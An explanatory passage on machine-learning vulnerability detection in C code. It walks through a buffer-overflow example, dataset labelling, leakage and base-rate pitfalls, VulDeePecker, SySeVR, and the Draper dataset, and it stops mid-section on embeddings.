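# Learned vulnerability detection in source code: how sequence models and word embeddings are used and where they fail

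## Background: labelled code, training and test sets, and detection scores

Learned vulnerability detection uses machine-learning models, mostly neural networks, to find security flaws in source code. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner does not allow. Each record in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list describes one vulnerability, while each entry in the public CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) list describes a type of weakness, such as CWE-119 for errors at the bounds of a memory buffer. *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (Shimmi, Okhravi and Rahimi, 2025) reports 321 CVE records for 1999 and about 29,000 for 2023.

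### A flawed function and its repair

The function below, in the programming language C, greets a user by name.

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[20];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The second line reserves room for 20 characters, called `buf`, and the third line copies the user's name into it. The copying routine, `strcpy`, copies the whole name without checking how much room there is. C also marks the end of every text with an extra character, so `buf` can hold a name of at most 19 letters. A 24-letter name needs 25 places, so `strcpy` writes the last five characters into whatever memory comes next, an error called a buffer overflow. *CWE-120*, the entry for this error in the catalogue maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE, has nearly the same example, with a long surname and an array of 20 characters.

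Often the program just crashes. But the stack, the area of memory that holds local variables such as `buf`, also holds the return address, where the processor continues once the function has finished. As MITRE's *CWE-121* explains, an attacker who controls the copied text can overwrite that address and make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *STR31-C. Guarantee that storage for strings has sufficient space for character data*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), includes a related overflow among its real cases. That overflow, CVE-2021-3156, let an ordinary user execute arbitrary code through Sudo, a standard Unix tool for running commands as an administrator.

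The repair takes one extra line.

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[20];
    if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)) return;
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The function now measures the name's length first and stops if the name is too long. Everything else is the same, including the call to `strcpy`. A vulnerable function and its repaired version are called a patched pair. These pairs are a hard test because a model that has only learned to associate `strcpy` with danger will flag both versions.

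The text of one function can show a flaw, but whether an attacker can reach it often depends on code elsewhere. If every other part of the program checks the length of a name before calling `greet`, for example, the flaw is still there but nobody can exploit it. Black (2025), in *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)*, therefore distinguishes a "weakness", a defect that may or may not lead to a vulnerability, from a "vulnerability".

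### The task, and the older ways of doing it

Most learned detectors take the text of one function at a time and label it "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", which researchers call function-level detection. The model usually produces a number between 0 and 1, and its users choose a threshold above which a function counts as vulnerable. A lower threshold catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms. Detectors differ in how they turn code into numbers and in the type of network they use. VulDeePecker, in 2018, used word2vec vectors and a network called an LSTM.

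Programmers already had static analysers, which look for flaws in code without running it. These tools typically trace data through the program to see whether outside input can reach a place where it can do harm, such as when a typed name reaches `strcpy`. Human experts write their rules. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) distinguishes the two kinds of error they make: false negatives, real flaws that the tool misses, and false positives, warnings about flaws that do not exist. Even a correct warning may concern a weakness that no attacker can use. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 analysers, found claims of detecting at least one exploitable vulnerability for only 11.8 per cent of them.

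The alternative is to run the program. Fuzzing tools generate many inputs, at random or by some algorithm, and detect crashes. A crash is good evidence because anyone can repeat it with the same input. However, fuzzing needs a program that builds and runs, and it can expose only flaws that its inputs reach. It is also slow. In *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, Russell, Kim and colleagues (2018) spent nearly a day of effort on this kind of dynamic analysis for roughly 400 functions from one module of the image library LibTIFF.

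Russell and colleagues hoped that a learned model could get around the limits of hand-written rules. Public repositories hold millions of functions, some of them flawed, and a model trained on enough of them might pick up patterns that nobody had written down. It would also need only the source text, not a working build of the program. This reasoning is sensible, but the approach requires a very large number of correctly labelled examples.

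### Where labels come from

Labelling code correctly takes a lot of work. Four professional security researchers spent 600 hours labelling and cross-checking Devign, a well-known dataset, according to *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026). Most datasets use labelling methods that take less work.

One option is to write flawed programs on purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a collection called SARD with more than 450,000 test programs, most of them synthetic and a page or two long. Its best-known component is Juliet, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) created for testing static analysers. Agency engineers wrote source files containing a flaw, and a template engine wrapped each flaw in different kinds of branches, loops and function calls, usually alongside harmless code that does a similar job. Version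 1.3, from 2017, has 64,099 test cases in C and C++ by NIST's count.

The label of a synthetic program is reliable, at least for the flaw its author intended, but the code looks little like real software. The user guide for NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++* (2012) warns that the simplicity of the cases may inflate a tool's results, and that the frequency of each flaw in the suite may be unrelated to its frequency in natural code. A model trained on Juliet can therefore become very good at recognising flaws in Juliet's test cases without becoming good at finding them in real software.

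Another option is to label real code with static analysers. Russell and colleagues used Clang, Cppcheck and Flawfinder. Security researchers on the team reviewed the 390 types of finding these tools can report and judged 149 to be likely security problems. A function was labelled "vulnerable" if it had a finding of one of these 149 types. This method takes little manual work and scales to millions of functions. But the labels include every mistake the tools make, and a model that fits them perfectly has only learned to imitate the tools. On the Juliet programs, where the right answers are known, the tools did poorly, with F1 scores of 0.45 (Clang), 0.37 (Flawfinder) and 0.05 (Cppcheck), on a scale where 1 is perfect.

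The most common source of labels for real code is the fixing commit, the recorded change that repairs a vulnerability. Projects keep their full history, so a researcher can look up the commit for a CVE and extract each changed function from before and after the fix. The researcher labels the old version "vulnerable" and labels both the new version and the functions the commit didn't change "safe". This method would label `greet` correctly.

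A developer who repairs one function may also adjust the functions that call it or tidy up some spacing, and the rule then marks the old versions of all the changed functions as vulnerable. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined by hand 50 randomly chosen functions that Devign labels as vulnerable. Only 12 of them (24 per cent) were. Experts had spent the 600 hours judging commits, many of which turned out to be unrelated to security, and the dataset's builders had then applied the usual rule to every function in them.

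The "safe" labels can also be wrong, since they mostly mean that nobody has reported a flaw yet. Sometimes the function alone doesn't contain enough information to determine the right label. Nong and colleagues describe an audit, called Mono, in which the auditors could not determine the underlying cause of the fix from the code supplied for about one CVE in six. Cleaning the labels does not help in those cases, because the model would need to see more of the program.

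Black names three properties of an ideal collection: realistic code, known bugs, and large volume and variety. Each source lacks at least one of them. Synthetic suites lack realism. Ordinary open-source code is realistic and plentiful, but nobody knows all of its bugs, and running an analyser over it does not reveal them all. Code linked to CVEs is real and has known bugs, but there is comparatively little of it.

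### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers divide the labelled functions into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters and the validation set to choose settings that training does not determine, such as the size of the network or the threshold for an alarm. They keep the test set aside to estimate how well the model works on new code, and the published score comes from this set. Russell and colleagues used 80 per cent of their data for training and 10 per cent each for validation and testing, a typical split.

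The score is meaningful only if the test set is new to the model. Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training, and it can happen unintentionally. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) mention a common form that matters for any detector built on word vectors, in which researchers compute the vectors from the entire dataset before splitting off the test set. They examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least partial leakage of some kind in 73 per cent of them.

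Detection scores depend heavily on how researchers split the functions into training and test sets. The simplest method is to assign them at random. Because programmers often copy code, a random split can put one copy of a function in the training set and another in the test set, a problem that the ReVeal study measured on real projects in 2020. Ding and colleagues point to subtler cases. One commit may fix the same mistake in five functions, four of which land in the training set and the fifth in the test set. Or the model may train on the repaired version of a function and be tested on the older, vulnerable version, so that it learns from code written after the code it is tested on.

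A split by project puts all of a project's functions in either the training set or the test set. The test then measures how well the detector works on a codebase it wasn't trained on, which is how most people would use it. A split by date puts the oldest functions in the training set and the newest in the test set, so the model has to predict later vulnerabilities from earlier ones. With either split, researchers still have to find and remove duplicates, because developers copy code between projects and old code reappears in new files.

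Splitting by project or by date usually gives lower scores than splitting at random, both because it reduces leakage and because it exposes distribution shift, a difference between the code a model was trained on and the code it is used on. Projects differ in their naming habits, libraries and typical mistakes, and all of these change over the years. A random split hides the shift because the training and test sets contain the same mixture of projects and dates.

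A better split, by date or by project, takes little work when the dates or project names are already recorded, but it is still far from standard. Splitting by date can also leave less data for training or change the proportion of vulnerable functions. Nong and colleagues looked at 90 vulnerability datasets for which leakage is a concern. The builders of 49 did not address leakage, while 13 datasets were split by date and 3 by project.

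### Scores and the base rate

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can flag a vulnerable function (a true positive, TP) or miss it (a false negative, FN). It can pass a safe function (a true negative, TN) or flag it by mistake (a false positive, FP). The usual scores are all ratios of these four counts:

- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags.
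- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe functions that it flags.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct.
- Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the number of functions, the share of all answers that are correct.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high.

Take a detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, which sounds good. Run it on 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. It flags 90 of the 100. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 safe functions, which makes 495 false alarms. A developer who works through the 585 alarms will find that about 15 per cent of them are real. Now run the same detector on a test set that is half vulnerable and half safe:

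| | 100 of 10,000 vulnerable | 5,000 of 10,000 vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 4,500 |
| False negatives | 10 | 500 |
| False positives | 495 | 250 |
| True negatives | 9,405 | 4,750 |
| Accuracy | about 95% | 92.5% |
| Precision | about 15% | about 95% |
| F1 | about 0.26 | about 0.92 |

Nothing about the detector has changed between the two columns. The only difference is the base rate, the share of the examined functions that really are vulnerable. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on it, but precision does. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

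precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

When b is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, and even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. In a starker example from Arp and colleagues, a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If there are 100 harmless cases for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

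Accuracy is the least useful of these measures when flaws are rare. A program that labels every function "not vulnerable" would be 99 per cent accurate on the 10,000 functions above, which is higher than the detector's accuracy, without finding any flaws. Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall instead, but warn that these are also misleading if the test set contains an unrealistically large share of vulnerable functions. Ding and colleagues also reject F1, because it combines missed flaws and false alarms into a single score, whereas a developer whose code is mostly safe needs above all to keep false alarms down.

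The base rate varies with the code. Ding and colleagues' PrimeVul dataset has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones, so about 3 per cent are vulnerable. At that rate, the detector from the example would have a precision of about 35 per cent. The vulnerable share across a whole project is probably lower, because PrimeVul takes its safe functions from the same commits as its vulnerable ones. If that share were 1 per cent, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent, at the same recall, for half of the alarms to be real.

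## VulDeePecker (2018): word2vec vectors and a bidirectional LSTM

Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) presented *VulDeePecker*, which they believed was the first system to find vulnerabilities with deep learning, meaning neural networks with several layers. Like Russell and colleagues, they wanted a network to learn from labelled examples what experts had previously defined by hand.

VulDeePecker is also meant to show developers where the flaw is. A warning about a function of several hundred lines still leaves them with most of the search, so VulDeePecker classifies a smaller unit, the code gadget. A gadget is a set of lines that depend on each other but need not be adjacent in the file.

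### From a library call to a code gadget

VulDeePecker builds each gadget around a call to a library function such as `strcpy`, because many vulnerabilities come from using these functions wrongly. Li and colleagues explain the procedure with a short program in which a function called `test` copies a string into an array. A program with the same layout looks like this:

```c
 1  void
 2  test(char *str)
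 3  {
 4      int size = 40;
 5      char buf[size];
 6
 7      puts("Copying");
 8
 9      strcpy(buf, str);
10  }
11
12  int
13  main(int argc, char **argv)
14  {
15      char *input;
16      if (argc < 2)
17          return 1;
18      input = argv[1];
19      test(input);
20      return 0;
21  }
```

The user types text on the command line, `main` passes it to `test`, and line 9 copies it into `buf` without checking its length. This is the same flaw as in `greet`.

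First, the system finds the library calls and sorts them into two kinds. A forward call, such as `recv`, takes in data from outside the program, so the relevant lines are the later ones that use this data. A backward call, such as `strcpy`, takes in nothing from outside, and the relevant lines are the earlier ones that determine its arguments.

Next, VulDeePecker uses Checkmarx, a commercial static analyser, to collect those lines for each argument into a program slice. The slice for `buf` consists of lines 4, 5 and 9. The slice for `str` begins in the other function, where the text enters the program, and consists of lines 13, 15, 18, 19, 2 and 9.

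The system then joins the slices into one gadget. It merges the lines that belong to the same function, removes duplicates, and puts the calling function before the one it calls. The result is lines 13, 15, 18, 19, 2, 4, 5 and 9.

Lines 16 and 17 are missing from the gadget. They determine whether the program reaches `strcpy`, but they do not change the value of either argument. Programmers call this a control dependency, and VulDeePecker follows only data dependencies. This is a serious limitation because a length check also creates a control dependency. The slice therefore leaves out the line that repairs `greet`, so both versions of that function produce the same gadget, and no amount of training could teach the model to tell them apart. Li and colleagues list the missing control-flow analysis among the system's limitations.

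### Renaming, tokens and the fixed length

VulDeePecker now removes comments and replaces the programmer's own names with generic ones. The example becomes:

```c
main(int argc, char **argv)
char *VAR1;
VAR1 = argv[1];
FUN1(VAR1);
FUN1(char *VAR2)
int VAR3 = 40;
char VAR4[VAR3];
strcpy(VAR4, VAR2);
```

Renaming keeps the keywords, operators, numbers and names of library functions. It also preserves which positions hold the same variable, since each name gets its own replacement within the gadget. But it discards the meaning of names the programmer chose, so the network can't use helpful hints such as a variable called `user_input` or a function called `check_length`.

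In return, the network cannot rely on one project's naming habits, and it has a smaller vocabulary to learn. Renaming reduces the number of distinct tokens in the dataset from 23,464 to 10,480. Each remaining token occurs more often on average, which gives the embedding more examples to learn from.

The system splits each renamed gadget into tokens, then pads short gadgets with zeros and truncates long ones so that all are 50 tokens long. It pads or truncates at the beginning of the gadget for a backward call such as `strcpy` and at the end for a forward call, so that the library call is always kept.

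The example has exactly 50 tokens, so it just fits within the limit. The dataset contains 6,166,401 tokens in 61,638 gadgets, an average of 100 per gadget, so a limit of 50 discards at least half of all the tokens. If the example were longer, truncation would first remove the lines that show where the text came from, and could then remove the size of the array.

### How word2vec turns tokens into vectors

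A neural network calculates with numbers, so each token needs a vector. Li and colleagues used word2vec, a tool based on two methods that Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues introduced for ordinary language in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). Both methods learn from unlabelled text by predicting words. The continuous bag-of-words method predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, while the skip-gram method predicts the neighbours from the word. Li and colleagues do not specify which one they used.

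Skip-gram goes through a text of T tokens and considers up to c neighbours on each side of every token. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) give the quantity that training maximises, the average log probability of the neighbours:

```
(1/T) × Σ over t, Σ over j, of log p(w[t+j] | w[t])

        t from 1 to T;  j from −c to c, leaving out 0
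```

Every token has two vectors, v for when it is in the centre and u for when it is a neighbour. The probability of finding token b near token a is

```
p(b | a) = exp(u[b] · v[a]) / (Σ over all tokens w of exp(u[w] · v[a]))
```

The dot product u[b] · v[a] is large when the two vectors point in a similar direction. Dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a window of two, the centre token `VAR4` in `strcpy(VAR4, VAR2)` has the neighbours `strcpy`, the opening bracket, the comma and `VAR2`. Training moves `VAR4`'s vector slightly towards the neighbour vectors of these four tokens and away from those of other tokens.

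The sum in the denominator is expensive when the vocabulary is large. A cheaper variant, negative sampling, replaces log p(b | a) with

```
log σ(u[b] · v[a]) + Σ over k random tokens n of log σ(−u[n] · v[a])
```

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The task is now to tell a real neighbour from k tokens drawn at random. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random tokens work well for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones.

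Tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The differences between vectors can also carry meaning. Mikolov and colleagues mention that, in English text, the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" lies closest to "Queen". In C, `strcpy` will probably end up near `strcat`, which appends one text to another, because programmers use them similarly. `strncpy` will probably be nearby too, although it copies only up to a stated number of characters, and that limit is what matters for safety. The training objective doesn't involve vulnerabilities, so the network that receives the vectors has to learn the difference between `strcpy` and `strncpy` from the labels.

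Word2vec, like the alternatives GloVe and fastText, produces static embeddings, so a token has the same vector wherever it occurs. This works well for `strcpy`, which always does the same thing, but less well for `VAR1`. Variable numbering restarts in every gadget, so `VAR1` may be a pointer in one and an integer in the next, and the two can be told apart only from the surrounding tokens.

### The LSTM cell

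The gadget is now a sequence of 50 vectors. A recurrent neural network processes the sequence one token at a time and updates a hidden state, a vector that summarises what has come before. The simplest version is hard to train on long sequences. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error, and calculating the effect of an early token means multiplying one factor for every later step. If each factor is 0.9, about 0.5 per cent of the signal remains after 50 steps. In the example, 35 tokens separate the first `argv`, the source of the dangerous text, from `strcpy`.

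A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector called the cell state, along with three gates that control it. Li and colleagues used the same form of the cell as Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*. At step t, with token vector x[t], it calculates

```
input gate     i[t] = σ(Wi x[t] + Ui h[t−1] + Pi c[t−1] + bi)
forget gate    f[t] = σ(Wf x[t] + Uf h[t−1] + Pf c[t−1] + bf)
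cell state     c[t] = f[t] ⊙ c[t−1] + i[t] ⊙ tanh(Wc x[t] + Uc h[t−1] + bc)
output gate    o[t] = σ(Wo x[t] + Uo h[t−1] + Po c[t] + bo)
hidden state   h[t] = o[t] ⊙ tanh(c[t])
```

Training sets the values of W, U, P and b. The function tanh produces numbers between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The gates take values between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets what fraction of the old cell state remains, the input gate sets what fraction of the new information is added, and the output gate sets what fraction of the updated cell state, after tanh, passes into the hidden state.

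The cell state helps an LSTM handle long sequences. When the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate is close to 0, the old cell state passes to the next step almost unchanged, and the training signal passes back almost unchanged too. In principle, an LSTM could store the fact that `VAR4` has room for 40 characters and still have it available at the call to `strcpy`, but a trained network may not actually do this.

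### Why the network runs in both directions

In an ordinary LSTM, the hidden state at a token depends only on the tokens before it. Li and colleagues thought this was not enough because both earlier and later statements can affect a library call's arguments. A call to `recv`, for example, comes first in its gadget, and everything that could make it dangerous comes afterwards.

A bidirectional LSTM therefore runs two LSTMs over the gadget, one from first token to last and one from last to first, and combines their hidden states at each position:

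```
y[t] = A × h_forward[t] + B × h_backward[t] + b
```

Schuster and Paliwal described bidirectional networks, which process a sequence in both directions, in 1997. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that this design combines easily with the LSTM, because the LSTM changes the units in a network and the bidirectional design changes only how they are connected. The benefit in speech recognition was modest. Graves and colleagues measured an error rate of 18.6 per cent with a bidirectional network and 19.6 per cent with a one-way network of about the same size.

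VulDeePecker stacks several bidirectional layers. Another layer shrinks their output, and a final layer uses it to classify each gadget as "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". Two or three bidirectional layers gave the best F1 scores. Training on the full dataset took about ten hours, after which the network classified 12,894 gadgets in 156 seconds. Extracting gadgets was much slower, taking roughly a third of a second each.

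### The data and the scores

Li and colleagues studied only two types of weakness, buffer errors (CWE-119) and resource management errors (CWE-399), such as mistakes in releasing memory. They took 840 programs from 19 open-source products with entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), NIST's catalogue of CVE records, and 9,851 programs (about 92 per cent of the total) from SARD, where most of the code is synthetic. The programs yielded 61,638 gadgets, 17,725 of them vulnerable.

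For real products, the researchers labeled a gadget vulnerable if it contained a line that the patch had deleted or changed, and they checked these labels by hand. They used only patches that delete or change lines, so the data excludes repairs like the one to `greet`, which only adds a line. For SARD, they used its own markings of the flawed lines. They found six wrong labels in a random sample of 1,000 gadgets.

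Li and colleagues deleted gadgets that had both labels. They attributed the conflicting labels partly to errors in the data-flow analysis. A flawed function and its repaired version can also produce identical gadgets with opposite labels, as `greet` would, so the deletion may have removed some of the hardest cases from the test.

VulDeePecker randomly assigned 80 per cent of the programs to training and 20 per cent to testing, which keeps all the gadgets from a program in the same set. But where SARD programs are variants of one template, as in Juliet, closely related programs can still end up in both sets.

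The table gives the main results in per cent. "Selected calls" means that the gadgets come only from calls to library functions that Checkmarx's rules link to the two weakness types, with 124 functions for buffer errors and 16 for resource management errors.

| Detector and test data | False positive rate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker, full set | 5.1 | 83.9 | 86.9 | 85.4 |
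| VulDeePecker, selected calls, both weaknesses | 4.9 | 93.9 | 91.9 | 92.9 |
| VulDeePecker, selected calls, buffer errors | 5.7 | 93.0 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| The SARD part of these buffer errors | 3.4 | 94.9 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| The real products among them (266 samples) | 22.9 | 83.1 | 78.6 | 80.8 |
| Checkmarx, selected calls, buffer errors | 43.1 | 58.9 | 39.6 | 47.3 |

Limiting the gadgets to calls on a list taken from expert-written rules raised F1 from 85.4 to 92.9 per cent. The system also needed an expert-built analyser to make the gadgets, so it still relied on expert work even though it was meant to spare experts from defining features.

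Checkmarx scored highest of the rule-based tools, ahead of the open-source scanners Flawfinder (27.7) and RATS (20.2). VulDeePecker scored far higher, at 90.5, but the comparison favours it because it was trained on programs from the same collection, while the rule-based tools were used unchanged.

The score on real products best indicates how VulDeePecker would work in practice, and it is clearly worse. Li and colleagues suspected that the network had too few real training examples, since the SARD part of the training data was about 18 times larger. They argued that the combined result was fairer because in practice one would train on all available data. That is a good reason to include SARD in the training set, but not in the test set, since nobody needs a detector to find flaws in SARD.

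Even the 80.8 depends on the high share of vulnerable samples, which the published figures imply was about half of the 266. If only 1 in 100 were vulnerable, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 3.5 per cent, or some 27 false alarms for every real flaw found. VUDDY, which looks for near-copies of known vulnerable functions, raised no false alarms on these samples but found only 4.9 per cent of the flaws.

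Li and colleagues also ran VulDeePecker on 20 versions of three products: the virtualization software Xen, the browser suite Seamonkey and the video library Libav. It found four vulnerabilities that the NVD did not list for these products and that the vendors had silently patched in later versions. Flawfinder found one of the four, and the other tools found none. This shows that the system can find flaws in real software, though all four were already on record for related products (the machine emulator Qemu, the browser Firefox and the video library FFmpeg). The training data drew on these related products too, so the network may have learned from the same mistakes. Li and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the system raised alongside the four vulnerabilities.

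### SySeVR: more starting points and control dependencies

*SySeVR* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018), by several of the same researchers, addressed VulDeePecker's main gaps. It starts slices from arrays, pointers and arithmetic expressions as well as library calls. It also follows control dependencies when tracing backwards, which brings in length checks like the one in `greet`, and raises the limit from 50 tokens to 500. Its dataset has 420,627 slices covering 126 types of weakness, though 14,000 of the 15,592 programs again come from SARD.

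In the main comparison, SySeVR reached an F1 of 92.6 per cent and VulDeePecker reached 66.6 per cent. Much of this difference is because the test included slices that VulDeePecker was not designed to handle. On library calls alone, SySeVR scored 88.8 per cent and VulDeePecker scored 81.0 per cent.

A more informative experiment compared the same networks trained on slices with and without control dependencies. The GRU in the table below is similar to the LSTM but simpler, and the convolutional network detects patterns in short stretches of tokens instead of carrying information from one token to the next.

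| Network | F1, data dependencies only | F1, data and control dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 62.2 | 83.9 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 68.3 | 85.2 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 72.3 | 85.9 |
| Convolutional network | 70.7 | 85.0 |

The choice of which lines to include mattered far more than the choice among these four networks. Adding control dependencies improved the bidirectional LSTM by 17 points. With them included, running the LSTM in both directions added only about one point. The convolutional network, which has no long-term memory, scored within a point of the best network.

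SySeVR detected 15 vulnerabilities in Libav, Seamonkey, Thunderbird and Xen that the NVD did not list for these products. Vendors had silently patched eight. The other seven were new to these products, though they too resembled known flaws in related software.

Li and colleagues also looked for the tokens at which SySeVR's output changed sharply. They traced many missed flaws to the word `if` or the tokens just after it, which are common in safe code, and many false alarms to library calls and their arguments, which are common in vulnerable code. An `if` is a spurious cue because a length check makes code safer but an irrelevant check does not, and the network apparently failed to distinguish the two quite often.

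### The re-examination by Arp and colleagues

Arp and colleagues checked whether VulDeePecker had the same kind of problem. They used the buffer-error part of its published dataset, which has 39,757 gadgets, 26 per cent of them labelled vulnerable. They read some of the gadgets by hand, noticed that certain array sizes seemed to occur in only one class, and counted the sizes across the dataset. Of 116 arrays with 32 elements, 115 were in safe gadgets, as were 96 of 100 arrays with 1,024 elements. A network trained on this data could learn to treat a 32-element array as a sign of safe code, although the size alone does not make code safe.

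These lopsided sizes are too rare to explain much of the score by themselves. The most common size Arp and colleagues list, by far, is 100, which occurs 6,364 times. Of those occurrences, 68 per cent are in safe gadgets, close to the 74 per cent of all gadgets in the dataset that are safe. So they trained VulDeePecker again and used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers and scores each input token's contribution. For every gadget in the training set, they recorded the ten highest-scoring tokens.

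The most common token in these lists was `INT1`, a generic name that often stood for a buffer size. It appeared for 71 per cent of gadgets, followed by an opening bracket at 61 per cent and an asterisk at 47 per cent. Commas and closing square brackets were also in the top ten. Such tokens are common in both safe and vulnerable C code, and Arp and colleagues concluded that the network relied on combinations of artefacts in the data. This evidence is suggestive at best because, as they admit, the scores are hard for a human to interpret. For example, an asterisk can mark a pointer, which may well be relevant to a buffer overflow.

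They also gave an example in which the cut to 50 tokens removes the line that gives the source text its value, so the network cannot determine the text's length. The gadget keeps its label, but nobody could work out that label from the remaining code. Arp and colleagues add that the size of the receiving array is also lost, because the preprocessing replaces numbers with generic names. That objection may apply only to their own version of the system, since Li and colleagues describe replacing the names of variables and functions, not numbers.

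Arp and colleagues' most telling test compared VulDeePecker with a much simpler model, a linear support vector machine. They broke each gadget into all its runs of three consecutive tokens, such as `strcpy` `(` `VAR4`, and ignored where in the gadget each run occurred. The support vector machine learns one weight for each run and adds up the weights of the runs that are present. The researchers also tried AutoSklearn, which automatically selects and combines standard models.

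| Model | Parameters | Recall at a 2.9% false positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 81.8% | 0.984 |
| Linear support vector machine | 66,000 | 96.3% | 0.986 |
| AutoSklearn | 850,000 | 89.4% | 0.982 |

AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen vulnerable gadget a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The three models have almost equal AUCs, but at a false positive rate of 2.9 per cent, the linear model missed 3.7 per cent of the vulnerable gadgets and VulDeePecker missed 18.2 per cent. A poor reconstruction of VulDeePecker is unlikely to explain this gap, because Li and colleagues reported a similar recall, 82.0 per cent, at the same false positive rate for buffer errors.

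Arp and colleagues think VulDeePecker probably just combines special tokens and does not use relations along the sequence. The comparison does not quite prove this, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways. But it shows that a model can score very well on this dataset without following a value from the command line to `strcpy`, so a high score is not evidence that a network has learned to do that. In 2025, simple word-counting baselines matched much larger models on newer datasets.

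Both models received gadgets, for which Checkmarx had already traced the data and discarded the unrelated lines. The linear model's success therefore does not mean that vulnerabilities are easy to find by counting tokens in raw code.

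## The Draper study (2018): 1.3 million functions labelled by static analysers

VulDeePecker learned mostly from synthetic programs and needed a commercial analyser to pick out the relevant lines. In the same year, Russell and colleagues at Draper, an American research laboratory, instead collected a very large amount of real code and gave their network whole functions. Other researchers still use the dataset, usually under the laboratory's name. Its main weakness is that static analysers supplied the labels.

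### Twelve million functions, of which one in ten remained

The functions came from public GitHub repositories, packages in the Debian Linux distribution, and Juliet. Debian's code is well maintained, while GitHub's is more varied and often of lower quality.

| | GitHub | Debian | Juliet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions collected | 9,706,269 | 3,046,758 | 121,353 |
| Functions kept | 782,493 | 491,873 | 11,896 |
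| Share of these labelled vulnerable | 7% | 6% | 45% |

Most of the loss came from very strict removal of duplicates. Russell and colleagues dropped any function whose simplified token sequence matched another's. They also dropped any function that, when compiled, had the same possible paths, kinds of operation and pattern of setting and using variables as another. Two functions that differ only in their names, comments or spacing therefore count as one. The paper reports that about 10.8 per cent of the functions remained, though the figures in its table give 10.0 per cent.

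The Draper study removed duplicates two years before the ReVeal study measured their effect on real projects. The Juliet suite shows why this was worth doing. In *An Analysis of C/C++ Datasets for Machine Learning-Assisted Software Vulnerability Detection*, Grahn and Zhang (2021) found that a random 80/20 split of the unfiltered suite leaves roughly 58 per cent of the test data overlapping with the training data. Russell and colleagues admit that near-duplicates are harder to catch, so some leakage may remain in the Draper data.

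Without Juliet, 1,274,366 functions are left. These make up the published Draper dataset, and about 6.5 per cent of them carry the label "vulnerable".

### A vocabulary of 156 tokens

The team wrote its own lexer, the program that splits code into tokens. It keeps C and C++ keywords, operators and separators, and replaces every text string with one placeholder. It splits whole numbers into digits, because sizes often matter for vulnerabilities. Library calls and types that seemed relevant to security get generic tokens, so `uint32_t`, `u32` and `DWORD`, three names for the same kind of number, share one token. All other names are replaced with a single identifier token. The vocabulary has 156 entries, compared with 10,480 in VulDeePecker.

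Russell and colleagues wanted code from different projects to look alike, and they feared that a more detailed vocabulary would encourage overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning general patterns. But the detector can no longer tell one variable from another. With `ID` for the identifier token, the check and the copy in the repaired `greet` become:

```
if ( strlen ( ID ) >= sizeof ( ID ) ) return ;
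strcpy ( ID , ID ) ;
```

If the programmer had measured the wrong text, `title` instead of `name`, the check would be useless and the overflow would still be there, but the tokens would be the same. VulDeePecker's numbered variables preserve this difference, as did an earlier Draper lexer described in *Automated software vulnerability detection with machine learning* (Harer, Kim and colleagues, 2018).

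The placeholder for strings hides other flaws. In C, `scanf("%s", buf)` reads a word of any length into `buf`, while `scanf("%19s", buf)` stops after 19 characters, which is safe for an array of 20. Both calls produce the same tokens. The tokens also omit the names of a project's own functions, so `check_length(name)` and `print_title(name)` both become `ID ( ID )`.

Removing duplicates makes this loss harder to notice. If a safe and a flawed function have the same tokens, at least one drops out of the dataset, so the test contains no such pairs for the model to get wrong.

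### Embeddings learned with the task

Unlike VulDeePecker, whose word2vec vectors came from a separate stage of training, the Draper network learns its token vectors together with everything else. Each token starts as a one-hot vector, a list of 156 numbers that are all 0 except for a single 1 at the token's own position. The network multiplies this list by a matrix to get 13 numbers:

```
e = E × x        x: one-hot vector with 156 entries
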